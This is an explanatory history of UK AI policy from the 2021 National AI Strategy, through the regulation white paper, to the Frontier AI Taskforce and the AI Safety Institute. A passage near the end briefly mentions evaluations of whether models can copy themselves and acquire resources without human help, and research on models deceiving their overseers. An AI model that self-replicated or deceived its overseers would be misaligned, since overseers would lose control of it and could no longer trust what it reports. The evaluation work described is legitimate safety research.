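# From the UK's 2021 National AI Strategy to the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute

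## What the 2021 strategy promised and what it said about AGI

Boris Johnson's Conservative government published the UK's *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan for artificial intelligence (AI), on 22 September 2021. Most of its roughly 64 pages concern growth through skills, research, computing power, business adoption, and rules that would encourage companies to build and use AI in Britain. Two passages discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. In them, the government said it took seriously the risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning a system that would pursue aims its makers did not intend.

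That declaration attracted more interest two years later than it had at the time. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government brought other governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. That month it also turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team set up earlier that year, into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The government had promised less in 2021 than the AGI passages alone suggest, and whether the strategy led to any of these later steps or merely came before them depends partly on those promises.

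### Where the strategy came from

The University of Birmingham traces the strategy to a 2017 report on growing the British AI industry. In April 2018 the government and the AI sector agreed an AI Sector Deal worth nearly £1 billion. The UK Government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* describes the bodies that came with it: the AI Council, a group of outside experts; the Office for AI, a government unit to deliver the deal's commitments; and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body on the ethical use of data and AI.

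The direct request for a national strategy came from the UK AI Council, whose *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 made 16 recommendations on research, skills, data and public trust, and adoption. The Council wanted the government to "double down" on recent investment and plan for "the next 10-50 years". On safety, it proposed a large research challenge to develop methods for "safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI", which it expected to speed up the use of AI across many sectors.

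The roadmap, which called for a strategy, does not mention AGI. This is mildly surprising, because the Council thanked many outside contributors, including Demis Hassabis, the head of the London AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The Council later ran a consultation programme while officials prepared the strategy, so the officials may have got the idea of AGI from Council members instead.

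Ministers took up the request quickly. In February 2021, the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) noted that the committee's message closely matched the roadmap. When the UK Government's *New strategy to unleash the transformational power of Artificial Intelligence* announced that a strategy would follow, Tabitha Goldstaub, the AI Council's chair, welcomed the adoption of the Council's "key recommendation".

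The Office for AI published the strategy. Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, and Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, signed a joint foreword that promised "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". The rest of the document has three parts, which the UK Government called pillars.

The investment pillar covers the inputs that AI developers need. It includes new visa routes, a study of computing capacity, and a National AI Research and Innovation Programme under UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. The programme's outline uses the phrase "frontier AI" loosely, to mean research at the leading edge. In 2023 the government began using the phrase as a term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

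The second pillar covers adoption. Research for the government had found that 27% of UK organisations had put AI into their business processes and 33% had no plans to. Ministers wanted to spread AI to more sectors and regions. The governance pillar covers regulation, technical standards, the public sector's own use of AI and, on the last page before its list of actions, long-term safety.

### Which bodies held AI policy

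Two departments shared responsibility for AI policy in 2021. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), under Dorries, presented the strategy to Parliament. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), under Kwarteng, was responsible for much of science and industrial policy. The Office for AI belonged to both, according to DCMS's written statement to Parliament on launch day, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021).

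The Office for AI was responsible for delivering the strategy and monitoring progress. It was also the secretariat for the AI Council, which met quarterly and had no executive power. The government still asked the Council to hold it to account for the actions in the strategy. This was awkward because the Council relied for its administration on the office whose work it was supposed to scrutinise.

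On 7 February 2023 Sunak, by then prime minister, split up BEIS and took the digital work out of DCMS. The UK Government's *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023) sets out the new arrangement, in which a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) under Michelle Donelan took over the relevant parts of both. AI regulation was among its priorities from the first day. The Office for AI moved too. Its *Office for Artificial Intelligence information collection and analysis privacy notice* describes it as a unit of DSIT but still names DCMS as the controller of the personal data it collects.

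A year later, in a statement of 6 February 2024 reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), Donelan told MPs that AI had become central to DSIT's wider work and that the department would drop the separate Office for AI branding. UKAuthority reported that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was also changing its name, to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The web page of the UK Government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* now directs visitors to DSIT's AI Policy Directorate, which the OECD lists as the body responsible for implementing the strategy. The Office for AI therefore kept its name for less than two and a half years of the ten-year plan.

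### The two passages on AGI

The earlier passage, on pages 17 and 18 under the heading "The longer term", opens with a warning against prediction. The UK Government observed that since the 1950s AI has gone through cycles of hype in which the promised results stayed "about 20 years away". It added that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but that concern about safety and about systems that do not share human aims "is by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

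The government's own "first focus" was on the economic and social effects of "autonomous and adaptive systems that exist today". It also took "the firm stance" that it had to watch how AI developed, "take seriously the possibility of AGI and 'more general AI'", and steer the technology "in a peaceful, human-aligned direction".

That page links to a 2016 *MIT Technology Review* article about worry over existential risk from AI, and to material on AI from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The government thought that full AGI would transform almost every aspect of life, but that other challenges could arrive much sooner and AI could reshape the world "long before any system 'wakes up'". It accepted a responsibility to look at both the extreme risks of AGI and the "dual-use threats" it already faced from technology with peaceful and hostile uses.

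The better-known passage opens a one-page section on page 60, "AI risk, safety, and long-term development". In a single sentence, the government says it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", along with the effects such a system would have on Britain and other countries, which it calls "unforeseeable". This goes further than the wording on page 17, which took the *possibility* of AGI seriously and so only kept an open mind about a technology. Here the government named a specific danger and accepted that the consequences might be impossible to foresee.

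The next sentence covers risks "here and now", such as deepfakes, targeted misinformation and attacks on critical infrastructure. The strategy then lists general intentions alongside work already under way in other parts of government. The government would use its powers over foreign investment against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". A forthcoming resilience strategy would review emerging technologies, the research programme's emphasis on AI theory would "support safety", and central government would work with the national security agencies to treat both narrow and more general AI as "a top-level security issue". Neither passage contains an estimate of when AGI might arrive or how likely it is to go wrong, or describes a development that would prompt the government to do more.

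The two sections fill about two of the strategy's 64 pages, and less than half of that concerns AGI. The term does not appear in the ministers' foreword, the executive summary or the summary of key actions. It is also missing from the written statement to Parliament and from the press release, the UK Government's *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, which included endorsements from Hassabis, Nvidia, Rolls-Royce, BT and a dozen others. A minister or journalist who relied on the summaries would not have learned from them that the government had a position on AGI.

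The commitments attached to the passage matter more than its length, because even a short official sentence can give civil servants permission to work on something they would otherwise have had trouble justifying.

### What the government committed itself to

A summary table sorts the strategy's several dozen actions into those for the next three months, the next six months, and the next twelve months "and beyond". Seven commitments are relevant to later developments in AI governance and safety. Counting from publication, the six-month deadline fell in late March 2022.

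| Commitment | Responsible body | Deadline | Promised output |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper on governing and regulating AI | Office for AI | Early 2022 | A document |
| Review of the computing capacity the UK needs for AI | Office for AI and UKRI | Within six months | A document |
| Plan for carrying out the strategy | Office for AI | "Later this year" (2021) | A document |
| Quantitative indicators of progress | Office for AI | No start date, then "at regular intervals" | Published figures |
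| Medium- and long-term horizon scanning for AI safety | Unspecified | Within six months | A standing function |
| Cross-government processes to assess long-term AI safety and risks | Office for AI | None | An activity |
| Work with national security, defence and researchers on catastrophic risks | Unspecified | Twelve months "and beyond" | An activity |

The white paper was the most developed of these. In 2018 the government had agreed with a House of Lords committee that existing regulators, such as those for medicines or financial services, should handle AI within their own sectors. By 2021 it saw that these regulators might contradict each other, overlap, or leave gaps between them. It proposed to test three options: removing some existing rules, keeping the sector-by-sector approach, or adding principles or rules for AI across all sectors. The government did not publish the white paper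 until March 2023.

A recent government report had suggested that Britain lagged behind the United States, China, Japan and Germany in large-scale computing, and the strategy noted a growing gap between the computing power available to large companies and that available to researchers. In response, officials were to carry out a computing review, studying the hardware that AI developers and users would need and its environmental impact.

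Anyone could check these two promises, and the promise of a delivery plan, by looking for the document on the due date, but the dates were not always firm. The plan was due "later this year" on page 10 but only "in the near future" on page 62. The indicators were a definite product, but the strategy gave no date for the first set.

The safety commitments are much harder to check. Horizon scanning means organised monitoring of technical developments to spot risks and opportunities early. It had a six-month deadline, but a function inside Whitehall leaves little public evidence, and it could be anything from a team with a budget to one official who reads the research papers. The promise also appears only in the summary table, not in the list of actions that closes the governance pillar. The cross-government assessment of long-term safety is in that list but not in the table, so it never received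 a deadline. The only detail given is that it would include "evaluating technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure".

The strategy states its commitment on catastrophic risks in two ways. In the summary table, the government commits to working with others to learn which public sector actions could "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". In the governance pillar, it aims to understand "how to anticipate and prevent" such risks and doesn't mention advancing AI. The difference may just be loose drafting, but the two aims could conflict in practice, and a department could satisfy either version by holding meetings.

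This vagueness had some justification, since in 2021 few people in any government knew what an assessment of long-term AI risk would consist of, and a precise target might have been the wrong one. But it also made it hard to tell whether the government had kept any of its commitments specific to long-term safety. The delivery plan and the indicators therefore mattered more than they first seem to. The government had promised "detailed and measurable" plans for the first stage, and these were the obvious place to turn an intention to assess risks into a named team, a budget and a date.

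### How readers received it in 2021

Researchers who already worried about advanced AI were pleased with the strategy. Soon after its publication, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, issued a joint statement. Both centres studied threats to humanity's survival. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh called it "particularly pleasing" that the government had highlighted the need for rigorous thinking about longer-term challenges, and credited it with "taking a leadership position".

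CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* gives a more specific reason for the welcome. It says the government had affirmed "for the first time" that it took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously, and calls this "significant progress". It also cites a parliamentary committee's criticism that the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's survey of threats to the country, neglected slow-moving risks and those unlikely to occur within two years. AGI was a clear example of a risk such a survey would miss. For people who had been trying to get long-term dangers onto the official agenda, one sentence in a paper presented to Parliament was a real gain, even though little had yet been done to act on it.

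General commentary focused on other topics. LBC's *Government bids to lead the way on AI with 10-year ‘superpower’ plan* (2021) led with global leadership and the planned white paper. Kaushik (2021), in *UK’s roadmap to AI supremacy*, asked whether an "AI War" between countries was heating up. The Global Government Forum's *UK makes bid to become global AI superpower* listed algorithmic bias, discrimination and the misuse of personal and financial data as the harms that regulators would have to deal with. The University of Birmingham's commentator found the strategy "reassuringly familiar" after earlier reports, which is fair for the three pillars but hardly fits the sentence on page 60.

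*Innovation and opportunity*, an academic review published at the end of the year (Kazim, Almeida and colleagues, 2021), treated the strategy primarily as a "signalling" document. On that view, the strategy's main purpose was to tell companies, regulators and other countries what direction Britain meant to take, and the AGI passage sent such a signal to a small audience already looking for one.

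## How the promised white paper became a regulatory framework

The white paper on regulation was due in early 2022, but the government missed that date and the next one it set. In May a minister told peers to expect it "later this year", as Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022) records. On 18 July the government published a shorter policy paper instead, and in a statement on the UK Parliament website (2022) a minister said the full version would follow "later in the year". In February 2023 Paul Scully, a minister in the new science department, said only that the Office for AI was "working at pace", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Donelan presented the white paper to Parliament on 29 March 2023.

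The policy paper, the Action Plan published the same day and the white paper give no reason for the delay. Political upheaval could explain the second missed date. Johnson announced his resignation eleven days before the policy paper came out, two more prime ministers followed within four months, and Sunak then reorganised the departments responsible. Upheaval does not explain the first missed date, which passed while Johnson and both of the strategy's sponsoring ministers were in office. A more likely reason is that the work was slow. Ten months after the strategy, officials described themselves as "still at the early stages" of deciding how to put their approach into practice.

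### What the Action Plan reported

The plan for carrying out the strategy was due in 2021 but was also late. The UK Government published it in July 2022 as the *AI Action Plan*, which mainly listed what departments had done.

Under investment, ministers reported funding for up to 2,000 scholarships on AI and data science conversion courses, money to double the number of Turing research fellows, new visa routes, and £117 million for doctoral training. They had also launched the review of computing capacity that the strategy had promised within six months, but ten months after the strategy was published, the review had not yet produced recommendations. Under adoption, they listed a defence AI strategy, research on how AI gets from the laboratory to the market, more than £7 million for a Home Office database of child abuse images, and an update to the crop map of England. Under governance, the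 government had issued a transparency standard for algorithms in the public sector, started a pilot AI Standards Hub, and funded an £8.5 million research programme on AI ethics and regulation.

So the government could show real progress on many of the growth promises. But the Action Plan does not mention AGI, catastrophic risk, or the horizon scanning for AI safety that was due by March 2022. It discusses safety in connection with medical devices, self-driving vehicles and military systems. The National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers intervene in takeovers of AI companies, is the only recognisable item delivered from the strategy's page on long-term risk. The plan lists it under skills and investment.

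Some of the missing work may have been secret, since the strategy had given the national security agencies a part in it. But the government chose to report its progress here and included even a crop map, so officials would probably have listed any unclassified work on long-term safety.

The government promised to update the plan every year. It also promised metrics, starting with baseline data on the size of the AI sector, and said it would return to them in later editions. In September 2026, the plan's official page was still online and listed no updates after the day of publication. The government may have released figures elsewhere, but it had not added the yearly account to that page that was meant to compare them with the strategy's promises.

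### The policy paper: regulate uses, and leave it to the regulators

The 2021 strategy had left the choice of regulatory model open. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) kept the sector-by-sector system and added six principles for all sectors. AI should be safe, fair, and suitably transparent and explainable. It should also be technically secure and work as designed. An identifiable person or company should always be legally responsible for it, and people should be able to contest its decisions.

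Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and the medicines regulator for medical devices, would decide what each principle meant in their own fields. The principles would be non-statutory, so no law would oblige regulators to apply them. The department wanted regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures first. It saw no need yet for legislation but did not rule it out.

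The department also chose to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The European Union was writing a fixed definition of AI, but the department instead described two characteristics: AI systems learn patterns that humans may find hard to explain, and they can act without continuous human control. Regulators could then write narrower definitions for their sectors. This approach is attractive because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and because a legal definition of AI dates quickly. Its weakness is that a developer can build a very capable general-purpose model, or in the extreme case AGI, before anybody has settled on a use for it. At that stage the model belongs to no sector, and rules that cover only uses barely apply to it.

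The department told regulators to put "high risk concerns" ahead of "hypothetical or low risks". Non-aligned AGI was a highly hypothetical risk in July 2022, so on a plain reading regulators were to leave it alone. Near the end of the paper, however, the department said it would have to consider how to ensure "an effective and holistic horizon scanning function" that covered both immediate and long-term risks. These positions could both hold if regulators dealt with present harms while a central team watched for later ones. But the department was only offering to consider how to set up such a team, nearly four months after the strategy's deadline for this kind of scanning.

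### What the white paper added

The delay allowed ministers to take account of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The policy paper had used language models for a few examples. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) gave them their own section, as the best-known type of foundation model.

The basic design stayed the same. Officials merged the principles on safety and technical security, leaving five. The other four still covered openness about how a system works, fair treatment, responsibility for results, and ways to challenge a decision.

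The government's wording on responsibility softened. In 2022 it said legal liability "must always rest" with an identifiable person or company. In 2023 it asked for "clear lines of accountability" and said it was too soon to make decisions about liability.

One of the two substantial additions was a possible legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Regulators would have to show that they had considered each principle, but could still conclude that their sector needed no action. The duty would not bind AI companies. The government would introduce it only after a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows", and would drop it if the voluntary system seemed to work.

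The other addition was a set of central government functions, a response to complaints from business that the 2022 scheme had too little coordination. Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look for risks that fell between regulators' remits, check whether the principles were working, and run a "sandbox" in which regulators would help companies bring new products to market. They would also carry out horizon scanning. In 2021 the government had promised this for AI safety, but its stated purpose was now to spot "emerging trends and opportunities" as well as to help identify new risks.

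The government mentioned AGI in Box 3.2, where it explained why it wanted a central team to assess risk. The team would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, and the two examples given are "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" and AI biosecurity. "Existential" is a stronger word than the 2021 strategy had used for the government's own view, and the government now proposed that a team monitor the risk. But it also called the probability low, which it had not done in 2021, and it gave no estimate or reasoning. It added in the same box that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk", which is sensible for minor product faults but odd to say alongside a risk to humanity's survival.

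Case study 3.9, on large language models, matters more for later policy. The government wrote that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, because this could stifle innovation and slow adoption. But it also raised the possibility of monitoring the most powerful models through the computing power used to train them, which might involve "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". Such requirements would themselves have been specific regulatory action. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, which outsiders can measure more easily than data or talent. Officials warned that monitoring it could become less useful if development moved towards open-source models.

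A reporting rule of this kind would apply to a model because of how its developer trained it, regardless of its later use. This was the only point where the government considered departing from its principle of regulating uses, and the idea did not go beyond a consultation question.

### One company under both schemes

The policy paper describes a fictional start-up whose software handles advice, sales and customer service. The company builds on someone else's large language model and hopes to move into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice, but it is holding back because it can't tell what compliance would cost. If it went ahead with financial advice, the model could invent a rule about pension withdrawals and a customer could lose money.

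Under the 2022 scheme, the Financial Conduct Authority would have interpreted the six principles for financial advice, and other regulators would have done the same for law and medicine, ideally in joint guidance. The start-up would have learned which licences it needed and whether it had to name a responsible individual. After the pension mistake, the authority would have acted under its existing financial rules. The principles would have added an expectation that an identifiable party be liable, most naturally the start-up, since regulators were looking at how AI was used.

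The 2023 scheme would have given the company more help. Officials would have looked for contradictions between the financial and medical guidance, and regulators might have written guidance specifically for language models. The company could have applied to the sandbox for advice from several regulators at once. However, the government wanted to begin with a single sector, so the pilot would have covered only one of the company's intended markets.

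The 2023 scheme would have done less about the mistake itself. The government recognised that a defect in a foundation model "could quickly affect all adapted products". If the false pension rule came from the underlying model, dozens of other companies might be passing it on, but each regulator would see only the cases in its own sector, and none would clearly have authority over the model's developer. Ministers feared that giving developers too much responsibility would hamper innovation and that giving too much to businesses using AI would slow adoption, so they left open how to divide it. The start-up would have had better guidance than in 2022, but it would have been less clear who would pay if the model was at fault.

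### The objections and the replies

Some regulators were worried that the principles lacked legal force, and told the government that they had no statutory basis for considering them. Regulators' powers were also uneven. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office can fine an organisation that breaks data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine one that breaks equality law. In response, the government proposed to introduce the "due regard" duty at a later date.

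The November 2023 King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, contained no AI Bill, as the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pointed out to Donelan. Soon afterwards Lord Browne, a Labour peer, compared Britain with the United States and the EU and said that British policy "may generously be described as masterly inactivity" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In January 2024 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, complained that ministers had delayed the white paper by a year and were now late in responding to the consultation on it. He told MPs that businesses were "deeply frustrated" by the uncertainty (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024).

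Donelan answered, in remarks quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, that the government wanted to understand the risks "before we lurch to legislate". This argument had some merit, since a law written to the original timetable would have come before ChatGPT and might have needed rewriting within a year. But it is a stronger argument against detailed product rules than against a duty to report large training runs, because the reports would have given the government some of the evidence it said it was waiting for.

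Critics also pointed to gaps between regulators. The government relied on its central functions to address these, but was slow to set them up. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2023), the government expected to respond to the consultation, issue the principles with guidance and design the central functions within six months. It took more than ten months to publish its response, in February 2024. The magazine Holyrood reported that Julian David, head of the trade body techUK, was still calling for ministers to get "the central function up and running" at that point.

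The government accepted that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and offered to monitor them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister later described the central risk function as "aligned with the calls to action" in that letter, and also mentioned the new Foundation Model Taskforce. This was a generous reading, because the letter mainly called for companies to pause training, though it also called for more public oversight.

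The February 2024 response changed little in practice. The government remained "committed to a context-based approach" without blanket rules for all AI, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper*, and asked regulators to publish their own plans by the end of April. The only real shift, according to CMS's *UK government publishes delayed update on AI policy*, was that ministers now accepted that legislation would eventually be necessary, though they proposed none.

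### UK law on advanced AI in late 2026

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, Britain had no such law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November, states that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". General laws on data protection, equality, consumer rights and product safety apply to many uses of AI, but the committee found no statutory power to inspect a model before release, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to halt a deployment. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to test their models.

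The closest thing to a change is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, published on 12 October 2026, ministers proposed to explore using the Bill for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and for protecting hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human control. They tabled the amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's modest purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

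Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the same clause as much broader. On this reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. This would finally give the state some power over developers, but still through how others used their models, much as the 2022 paper had envisaged. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the Bill as still going through Parliament.

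Ministers have agreed on little else. In October the government was struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected both a new law on frontier AI and a legal duty to have models independently tested before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

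In 2023 ministers had feared that early legislation would burden businesses in Britain, whereas Reynolds feared that foreign developers would withhold their best models. The evidence for his concern is thin. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The UK had no frontier AI law, so other things must already have been causing delays there. The EU figure was only four percentage points higher, despite a much more extensive AI law. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

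## How the Taskforce was built and became the AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute grew out of a plan to help Britain build and use AI. In the Integrated Review Refresh, a March 2023 update of its foreign and security policy, the UK government pointed to the launch of ChatGPT and promised a joint taskforce with industry to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models". "Sovereign" meant that Britain should have some ability of its own instead of depending entirely on foreign companies. The taskforce would advise ministers on where to act and invest to benefit society and the economy. The government did not mention any danger from the models in the paragraph announcing the taskforce.

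The AI Council recalled in *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023) that it had sent a memo in December 2022 urging rapid action to build national capability. The experts who had asked for the 2021 strategy therefore also helped make the case for the Taskforce, by pointing to an opportunity.

### How evaluating risk became the main task

Presenting the white paper on 29 March, Donelan (2023) told MPs in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* that the Taskforce would "ensure the UK builds its capability". This was a shorter statement of the Taskforce's March purpose.

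The UK government announced the Taskforce's funding on 24 April in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The announcement mentions safety often, but mostly as a means to adoption, on the grounds that businesses and the public would adopt foundation models only if they trusted them. Ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure for the models and on buying AI for public services, and expected the first public-service pilots within six months. Donelan also called safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop". This phrase allowed ministers to present safety research as a kind of capability-building, and so to change the Taskforce's direction without admitting to a change of purpose.

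On 18 June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* reversed the order, putting safety research first as a "key focus" for the months before the autumn summit. The Taskforce would study the risks of AI and contribute to work on international standards. Ministers still spoke of economic opportunities, but no longer detailed how the Taskforce would pursue them.

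On 7 September the team took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said the Prime Minister had given it the mission of building a research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Ministers gave the same reason for the new name twelve days later, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), and told MPs that the Taskforce would also strengthen British AI capability and "deliver public sector use cases". Nobody had formally dropped the purpose set in March, but what had been the team's whole job six months earlier now came last in a list of aims.

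The same statement announced that DSIT had set up the central AI risk function proposed in the white paper, and that the Taskforce would supply some of the function's expertise. The function was the first organisation with an announced duty to do roughly what the 2021 strategy had promised under horizon scanning for AI safety. It was announced about eighteen months after the deadline.

### The design

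Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, the small team that had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. They wanted "the same agility and delegated authority", with an outside chair who reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

The Taskforce had less authority than that suggests. It was part of DSIT, whose most senior civil servant, as accounting officer, answered to Parliament for the department's spending. The usual Treasury controls and the department's rules on conflicts of interest applied. The Taskforce was unusual mainly in having direct access to Downing Street, which must have helped it recruit staff and get companies to respond.

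The comparison with vaccines has another weakness. The Vaccine Taskforce was buying a product from companies that wanted to sell it. But the AI team needed access to unreleased models, which their developers had no obligation to share and some commercial reasons to withhold.

### Ian Hogarth

Ian Hogarth, the chair, had founded Songkick, a concert listings start-up, and the venture capital fund Plural. He had also co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. His April 2023 essay in the *Financial Times*, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", argued that a few companies were racing towards systems they did not know how to control, with little democratic oversight. Ministers appointed him two months later, presumably knowing his views.

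The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records a calmer version that Hogarth gave to a House of Lords inquiry on 12 September. He told peers that the computing power developers put into a single model had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, and that another million-fold increase was possible in the next ten. Investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI, he said, had risen from $20 million to $20 billion. Asked whether the technology was overhyped or underhyped, he said underhyped. He did not accuse the companies of bad faith, and said OpenAI had made "a really earnest effort" to test GPT-4 before releasing it. But he objected that developers were "marking their own homework" and that the state lacked the expertise to check it.

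His investments were a problem because he had put money into some of the companies whose products the Taskforce might test. The government said when it announced his appointment that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or tools to make them safe. In September he told the committee that he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, had reviewed all his investments and decided which fell within the Taskforce's scope. The post was unpaid, and he admitted there was "some definite lunacy" in selling valuable shares to take it.

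Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, had asked in particular about Hogarth's business, which was still investing in start-ups. His answer covered his existing investments but not how the department would treat new ones. She suggested that DSIT publish the arrangements to protect Hogarth himself. He welcomed the scrutiny but thought there was a case for waiting until the sales were complete. The safeguards sound serious, but the public could not yet verify most of them.

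### The case against a narrow team

Peers at the same hearing worried more about the makeup of Hogarth's team than about Hogarth himself. Baroness Harding pointed out that the advisory board had no ethicist or civil society representative. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and the head of GCHQ. Harding doubted that a team of only AI researchers could design good safeguards. Hogarth replied that start-ups that try to do everything tend to get nothing done, that the Taskforce was eleven weeks old, and that the board also included a practising GP.

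Harding then asked whether the Taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than create opportunities. Hogarth replied that it was "a sequencing challenge", with the national security risks coming first and the benefits after. This was reasonable for a small team with a summit seven weeks away, though a temporary body that postpones half of its remit may never get to it.

Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had led the AI Council's work on foundation models, made a more practical criticism. In his experience, a separate central team takes in specialist knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation. He also wondered why the work was not in the Ministry of Defence if security was the priority. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a London company that released open models, welcomed the Taskforce but wanted sustained public investment to reach well beyond the three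 or four Californian companies at the frontier. His company stood to gain from such a policy, but his argument was close to the government's position in April.

### What the progress reports counted

Hogarth published three progress reports in eight months, reporting more regularly than the government had on the 2021 strategy. The main figure in the reports was the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI.

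| Date | Researchers | Combined years of experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 | None reported |
| September 2023 | 10 | Over 50 | First group named, no total |
| 30 October 2023 | No figure | 150 | 11 |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 | Over 20 |

When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. Donelan had recruited that researcher in April. The security agencies may have had specialists of their own, but the lead department for AI had almost no frontier AI expertise 21 months after the strategy had promised to evaluate technical expertise in government.

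Hogarth told peers that hiring was hard because candidates could earn ten times as much in the private sector. When Harding said that £100 million should buy quite a lot of researchers, he asked her how many he should have. He also said that most of the spending so far had gone on recruitment.

Total years of experience is a fair measure of whether the Taskforce could recruit established researchers, but a poor measure of anything else. It distinguishes a team of such researchers from a team of recent graduates, and it is hard to raise without persuading experienced people to join. But the reports do not define "frontier AI experience" or explain how they count people such as Yarin Gal, the first research director, who kept his post at Oxford. The total counts one person with ten years of experience the same as ten people with one year each. It also rises without new hires, since a team of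 23 gains nearly six years every three months if nobody leaves. And it does not measure whether the tests were any good or whether a developer ever changed a model because of them.

Growth slowed after the summit. The team added about 100 years of experience in the seven weeks to 30 October, but only 18 between November and January. Hogarth (2024) still called the figure the "core KPI" (key performance indicator) in *AI Safety Institute*. Two prominent early recruits, David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury, had stepped back. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, was arriving as a research director, and Hogarth was aiming for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024.

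The Taskforce's partners included Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) added Apollo Research, which studied whether models might deceive the people overseeing them. For the summit, the team also prepared short demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The government was now paying for experiments on loss of control, which is close to what the 2021 strategy had meant by "non-aligned" AGI.

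### Computing power

The Taskforce also needed computers to run its experiments, which involved it in one of the strategy's promises for growth, the computing review. By then called the Future of Compute review, it reported in March 2023, about a year late. It recommended a dedicated AI Research Resource for researchers and an "exascale" computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. The Budget that month provided around £900 million for the two.

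In April ministers wanted the Taskforce to help direct this money towards British capability in foundation models. By October the argument for the spending had shifted towards safety, as had the Taskforce's mission. Hogarth's team wrote of a "compute divide" between industry and public researchers, and wanted large machines for safety work, such as studying what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The Taskforce supported DSIT and the University of Bristol in setting up Isambard-AI, the first part of the AI Research Resource. Isambard-AI was to have thousands of specialised chips, which would make it one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers.

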